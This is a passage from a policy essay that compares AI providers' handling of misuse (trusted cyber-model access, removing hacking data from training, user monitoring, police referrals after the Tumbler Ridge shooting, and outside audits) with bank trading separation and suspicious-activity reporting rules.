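Customers who can't get access themselves may benefit through a supplier that has it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners that use its cyber models to protect their own clients. Most are large firms, such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco, but some are specialists, such as SpecterOps. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced similar plans and a $35 million fund for the security of open-source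 software. These schemes help clients more than they help the small firms that compete with OpenAI's partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to the models as a new source of competitive advantage, and the companies that grant access also sell their own security products.

### Leaving the capability out

A provider doesn't need to ask about a user's purpose if its model can't do the harmful work. In October 2026 Moonshot tried to move in that direction by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%.

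The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model. This is probably because hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can follow how a large program works and notice where it goes wrong has learned most of what it needs to find a vulnerability, even if it has never read about attacks. To remove more of the skill, Moonshot would have had to make the model worse at programming.

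The safety benefit of a 9.5-point drop in the score depends on how people use the model. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and the test score is the chance of success at each step. The chance that the whole attack works falls from $0.905^5\approx 61\%$ to $0.81^5\approx 35\%$ if the attacker gets one try at each step, but only from about 96% to 83% with two tries. This calculation assumes that failures are random. If the model consistently fails at certain tasks because it lacks the knowledge, trying again won't help, and the benefit is larger. Readers can't tell from a single score whether failures are random or consistent.

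Removing the material also weakens the model for defenders, who get the same version as attackers. Moonshot can't restore the missing skill for a verified hospital or bank by turning off a safeguard. The removal seems to have had only a modest effect on everyone else, since Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a general index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It might have scored higher without the removal.

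Moonshot has a particular reason to accept these drawbacks. In November it published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Moonshot can't monitor those copies or verify the people who use them, and users can run them without any separate classifier. The copies still lack whatever the model didn't learn, unless someone trains them further. Attackers can do that if they have suitable data, skill and computing power.

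Removal probably works better for specialised facts than for general skills. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of small language models. This did little harm to the models' other abilities, and long attempts to retrain them did not restore the missing knowledge. The models could still use the dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. An intruder can also give a model public guides to hacking, and a model that is good at programming will use them more easily than a model with no training in biology will use a paper on viruses.

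A company could combine both approaches by training its public model without attack material and training a second model on that material for verified users. OpenAI already trains separate cyber models, but its public models still have much of the same skill. In one OpenAI test, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because the cyber model's reports were sometimes too brief.

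### Keeping trading out of banks

American bank law once relied on a similarly blunt restriction. Four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, known as the Glass-Steagall Act, separated deposit-taking from most of the securities business. No firm could both take deposits and make markets in corporate bonds, though banks could still deal in government bonds. Under such a law, nobody has to tell desk A from desk B, because both would be illegal at a deposit-taking bank and legal at a securities firm.

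Thomas Hoenig and Charles Morris, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, proposed a modern separation in 2011. Their paper, *Restructuring the Banking System to Improve Safety and Soundness*, would have made banks give up market making as well as proprietary trading, partly because banks could easily disguise one as the other. They also argued that banks should not trade with the money they can borrow cheaply because the government protects depositors. That argument applies equally to desk A's and desk B's risks, so it doesn't depend on motive. A clear separation also leaves less room for the disputes over customer demand, inventory limits and metrics that took up so much of the Volcker Rule.

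The strongest objection is that separation moves trading risk to other firms, as Duffie feared the Volcker Rule would. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, whose collapses worsened the 2008 crisis, were securities firms without large deposit businesses. They relied on short-term loans that lenders could quickly refuse to renew. Washington Mutual, a deposit-taking bank that failed the same year, lost its money on home loans, which Glass-Steagall had always allowed. Hoenig and Morris recognised the risk of this shift to other firms and also proposed changes to the short-term lending markets. Separation would need such changes to work well.

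Customers would probably also pay more to trade, at least for a while. Bao, O'Hara and Zhou found that even under the Volcker Rule, other dealers had not fully replaced the banks in newly downgraded bonds. A complete separation would force those dealers to take over all of the banks' market making. Banks would also lose some of the benefit of combining businesses whose profits rise and fall at different times. Senators Merkley and Levin would consider some loss of trading worthwhile, which is reasonable if the new firms can fail without a public rescue.

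Separation can also weaken over time. Glass-Steagall barred banks from affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in the securities business, and left regulators to decide what "principally" meant. In 1987 the Federal Reserve let banks' affiliates earn up to 5% of their revenue from securities business that the banks themselves couldn't do. By 1997 it had raised the limit to 25%, and in 1999 Congress repealed the ban on affiliation. The revenue limit was easy to measure, but banks could still press regulators to raise it.

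Even a strict separation leaves some questions about purpose. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office was investing surplus deposits when it made the London Whale trades, and a separated bank would still have deposits to invest and loans to hedge. Congress did not pass the new Glass-Steagall bill that Senators Elizabeth Warren and John McCain introduced in 2013, which would have kept deposit-taking banks out of complex derivatives and swaps. The bill would have stopped the Whale trades whatever their purpose, but would also have made honest hedging harder.

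Britain adopted a milder separation, called ring-fencing, in rules that took effect in 2019. A large banking group must keep ordinary customers' deposits in a separate subsidiary with its own capital, while another part of the group can trade. The subsidiary may not do most trading, but it may use derivatives whose main purpose is to reduce its own risks. Supervisors still have to judge whether a trade is really a hedge, but only in the subsidiary, which has no market-making desk where traders could hide a bet.

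## Reports to the authorities and outside checks

Even an AI provider that chooses its users carefully will sometimes find one who seems to be planning a crime. It can close the account, but it can't search a house or arrest anyone, so it has to decide whether to tell the police. American banks make the same decision about their customers thousands of times a day.

Under the Volcker Rule, a bank reports on its own traders and has an obvious reason to make them look good. An AI provider that monitors its users is in much the same position as a bank that reports a customer, because the suspect is somebody else. The provider might lose a paying customer, but it has little reason to hide that customer's crime. It is more likely to worry about being blamed for a crime it failed to report.

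### What banks report about their customers

Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime so that they look legitimate. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records of their customers' transactions and report some of them to the government. One kind of report requires no judgment about purpose, because banks must file it whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Criminals can avoid this report by making several smaller deposits, which is called structuring.

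Since 1996, banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction involves a crime. This generally applies to transactions of $5,000 or more, according to GAO. Suppose a restaurant deposits $9,500 in cash on three Mondays in a row. The owner may be hiding drug money, or the restaurant may take in about that much every weekend. The bank has to judge which is more likely from what it knows about the business.

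The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and investigators from many agencies can search them. A bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a report. But it may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, as regulators confirmed in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). Such questions let an honest restaurant owner clear up the matter, but they also give a dishonest one a hint that the bank is watching.

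### From alert to investigation

A bank's software raises alerts about unusual transactions, staff review the alerts, and the bank reports the cases that still look suspicious to the authorities. The best-known figures come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a large-bank trade group that wants the rules changed. In 2017 the 19 banks in the survey reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. If that share applied to all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 would have led to a follow-up.

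The 4% figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can read them in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 63.9 million searches of its data that year. Businesses of all types filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the same year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Banks and credit unions filed about 2.2 million in calendar year 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). The accounting firm's total for all businesses is only 4.1 million, and the different twelve-month periods don't obviously explain the gap between that and FinCEN's figure. Just ten businesses filed about 45% of the reports in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

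The most informative figures on how investigators use these reports come from the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators. In 88.6% of the cases they opened in the 2025 fiscal year, the main suspect was associated with at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing, but only 11.7% of their cases began with such a filing. So these investigators mostly use the database to look up people they already suspect. The FBI linked 38.8% of its active investigations of complex financial crime to bank reports, but a link doesn't show that the report made a difference.

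Nobody has good figures on how often reports lead to convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely did not record how they used the reports, so FinCEN could not tell banks which ones had helped. The Justice Department has since improved its statistics, but GAO's call for government-wide data on investigation outcomes was still open in early 2026, according to its *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024, since updated).

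FinCEN surveys users of its data, and 91% of those who answered in 2025 said the data were valuable. However, FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful, and GAO found that only 2% to 10% of users answered the surveys from 2018 to 2022. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that investigators will always value more information and should have needed a warrant for those 63.9 million searches.

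A bank that gets no feedback on its reports can't easily learn which alerts are worth reporting, but it does hear from bank examiners. In 2018, Greg Baer complained to a Senate committee on behalf of the industry that examiners graded banks on things they could count, such as alerts and reports filed (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). A bank graded this way has good reason to file a doubtful report.

### When more reports tell investigators less

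Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, worked out what happens when the government punishes banks only for the reports they fail to file. In the economist's model, a bank pays to check each transaction and sees either a suspicious sign or a reassuring one, neither of which is fully reliable. The government later uncovers some of the laundering that the bank did not report, and fines the bank for it. The bank never pays for reporting an innocent customer. It therefore files a report whenever

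$$\beta\,I\,F>c$$

Here $\beta$ is the probability of laundering given what the bank has seen, $I$ is the chance that the government uncovers an unreported case, $F$ is the fine, and $c$ is the cost of filing a report. If $F$ is large enough, filing is worthwhile even when $\beta$ is tiny.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of transactions are laundering and the sign is right 90% of the time. Checking a transaction costs $5, filing a report costs $200, and the government uncovers a tenth of unreported laundering. The probability of laundering is 8.3% after a suspicious sign and 0.11% after a reassuring one. The table shows what the bank does at different fines, and what investigators find if they can examine only 500 of 10,000 transactions.

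| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Reports filed | Reports that are right | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $30,000 | Doesn't check or report | 0 | none | 5 |
| Between about $30,000 and $1.8 million | Reports suspicious signs | 1,080 | 8.3% | about 42 |
| Above about $1.8 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 1% | 5 |

At the highest fines, investigators do no better than if the bank had reported nothing. Takáts suggests lowering the fines or charging banks a fee for each report. In this example, a $200 fee would double the cost of filing, and the bank would report everything only once fines reached about $3.6 million. In the model, fines should also fall when a crime becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more. If it uncovers a fifth of unreported cases instead of a tenth, a fine of $0.9 million is enough to make the bank report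 everything.

The American evidence that Takáts cites fits the model but doesn't prove it. FinCEN's fines for failures to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. That is consistent with the model if Italian banks had been reporting too little.

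Takáts also assumes that a report can't convey how suspicious the bank is, but real reports include a written explanation. An investigator who searches for one person's name also doesn't have to read the other 4.8 million reports. Excessive reporting therefore does the most harm when investigators rely on reports to find new suspects. When they already have a suspect, extra reports mainly harm the privacy of the innocent people in the database.

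### The 2026 proposal for banks

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would reduce the pressure to report everything. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) distinguishes the design of a bank's anti-money-laundering programme from its day-to-day operation. FinCEN generally would not penalise a bank whose programme design meets the rule's requirements unless the bank had a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. Banks would put more effort into risky customers and less into safe ones. A banking regulator would normally have to give FinCEN thirty days' notice before taking significant action against a bank.

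The public had until 9 June to comment, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (April 2026)* (2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, and Morrison Foerster still described both rules as proposals in late October.

In terms of Takáts's model, the rule would lower the expected fine for missing a single case. It would not charge banks for useless reports, but FinCEN would consider whether a bank had provided "highly useful information" before acting against it. This incentive is sensible, but it requires investigators to record which reports they found useful, and GAO found that they mostly don't.

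The proposal also shares a weakness with the Volcker Rule's presumption of compliance, because both make a bank's own judgment harder to challenge. Under the proposal, examiners and auditors should not "substitute their subjective judgment" for the bank's. This protects a bank from an examiner who wants more reports for their own sake, but it could also protect a bank whose alerts are badly designed.

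### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself, as DW reported. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered contacting the police.

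Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by a law firm that represents plaintiffs, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the user's account, that some wanted to call the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

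The letter doesn't describe the conversations, so readers can't judge whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision. But a threshold that requires imminent planning will miss people who reveal violent intentions without discussing a date or a weapon. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible for such cases, and mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult ones. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account under the new criteria. OpenAI had begun to revise the criteria "several months" before the letter, so rechecking old bans might have led to a referral before the attack.

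OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It had found the attacker's second account only after her name became public. Direct contacts matter because a warning about violence has to reach the right local police quickly. A central database like FinCEN's would not ensure that by itself. Only 1% of local US law enforcement agencies had direct access to FinCEN's database, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*.

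A lower threshold also leads to more harmless people being reported to the police, as an invented example shows. Suppose a provider bans 20,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of their owners will go on to attack someone. With a high threshold, the provider refers 100 accounts to the police, including three of the ten. With a lower one, it refers 4,000, including eight. The provider thus identifies five more future attackers but also reports 3,895 more harmless people, including novelists and teenagers in distress.

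That could easily be worthwhile if the police or a social worker pay a friendly visit. It is less likely to be if armed officers arrive, or if the police can't follow up 4,000 referrals properly. A missed attacker is more likely to make headlines than a needless visit to a novelist. Even without fines, AI providers therefore face the one-sided pressure that Takáts describes, and they are likely to report more after Tumbler Ridge whether or not the extra reports help.

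### Compelled monitoring and the Fourth Amendment

American providers already have some freedom to report users. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts what they may do with people's communications, except with consent or in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) concludes that providers can share critical threat information but have no clear obligation to do so. OpenAI's original threshold was close to the emergency exception. A provider that reports much weaker cases may have to rely on its users' consent, and lawyers often question whether agreeing to a privacy policy is enough.

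Congress could require more, but if the law compels a company to search its customers' data, users could challenge the search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment doesn't restrict a private company that searches for its own reasons, but a company that searches because the law compels it may be acting for the government.

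The law on images of child sexual abuse avoids this difficulty. Online services must report the images they find, but they don't have to look for them. Appeal courts have upheld the law on that basis, and one wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". But a company can avoid the duty by not looking. An AI provider might encrypt users' conversations, or run its models on users' own devices, where it can't see what they write.

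Congress could instead require providers to keep records, as banks must. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records. Two years later it decided that people generally can't expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to a bank. If courts treated conversations with an AI model like bank records, mandatory record-keeping would probably be lawful.

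In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), however, the Supreme Court protected records of where people's phones had been, although phone companies held them. De Mello Barreto draws three tests from the decision:

- Does the information reveal a great deal about a person? Conversations with an AI model often reveal more than a location does.
- Is the collection broad and comprehensive? It is becoming so as more people use the models for more things.
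- Is the collection automatic and hard to avoid? This is the weakest argument for protection, because users still choose what to type, though it will get stronger as companies build AI into ordinary software.

De Mello Barreto concludes that courts might accept narrow record-keeping but would be suspicious of blanket monitoring. A safer law would have automated systems look only for specified dangers such as biological weapons, forbid providers to hand over conversations that were not flagged, and set dates for deleting the rest. It would also bar the police from using the records to pursue lesser crimes. This last limit may be the most important, because the police could also use a database built to catch terrorists to find tax evaders.

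California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to report AI safety incidents within 72 hours. A narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These incidents include events such as a catastrophe caused with a model's help, but the law doesn't require developers to report a customer for asking suspicious questions.

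A user banned by one provider can also move to another. US law partly addresses this problem for banks by letting them share information about suspected money laundering and terrorism. More than 7,200 financial institutions had registered to do so by the 2025 fiscal year, and about 65,000 suspicious activity reports that year mentioned the arrangement. AI providers could try something similar, but a mistaken ban at one company might then lead all the others to ban the same person.

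### What outsiders can check

Providers publish threat reports on misuse they have stopped, such as Anthropic's accounts of the 2025 espionage campaign and the dating-app studio. Other companies can learn from these cases, but the provider chooses which ones to publish and can't report misuse it didn't notice. As with the Volcker metrics, outsiders don't see the underlying data. If providers also published annual totals of the accounts they flagged, reviewed, banned and referred to the police, the public would learn more about how the system works without learning how to evade it. In its letter, OpenAI commits to work on transparency about its referrals but doesn't promise particular figures.

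Appeals from banned users give some evidence of wrongful bans, but they can miss most of them. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 200 of those 1,000 users appeal and half succeed, the provider will reverse 100 bans, or 1% of the total, although 10% were wrong. Many honest users will open an account with a competitor instead of appealing. A provider could get a better estimate by having new reviewers recheck a random sample of bans. Neither method would help someone the provider reported to the police but did not ban, since that person may never find out.

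Outside auditors could examine all of this. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what standards the controls must meet.

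Auditors would find it hard to measure missed cases by reading conversations. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful and monitoring catches 90% of those, only about 1 unflagged conversation in 100,000 is a missed case. An auditor would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations to have a 95% chance of finding even one, and this would seriously intrude on the people who wrote them. Creating test accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse would take less work and better protect users' privacy. If monitoring caught 180 out of 200 such accounts, the auditor could estimate that it detects 90% of those kinds of misuse, give or take about 4 points. The test would not measure how well monitoring detects kinds of misuse that the auditor hadn't thought of.

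The new standards should also let auditors question a company's policies. According to OpenAI, its reviewers applied the referral threshold in force in June 2025. An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the policy would have found nothing wrong.
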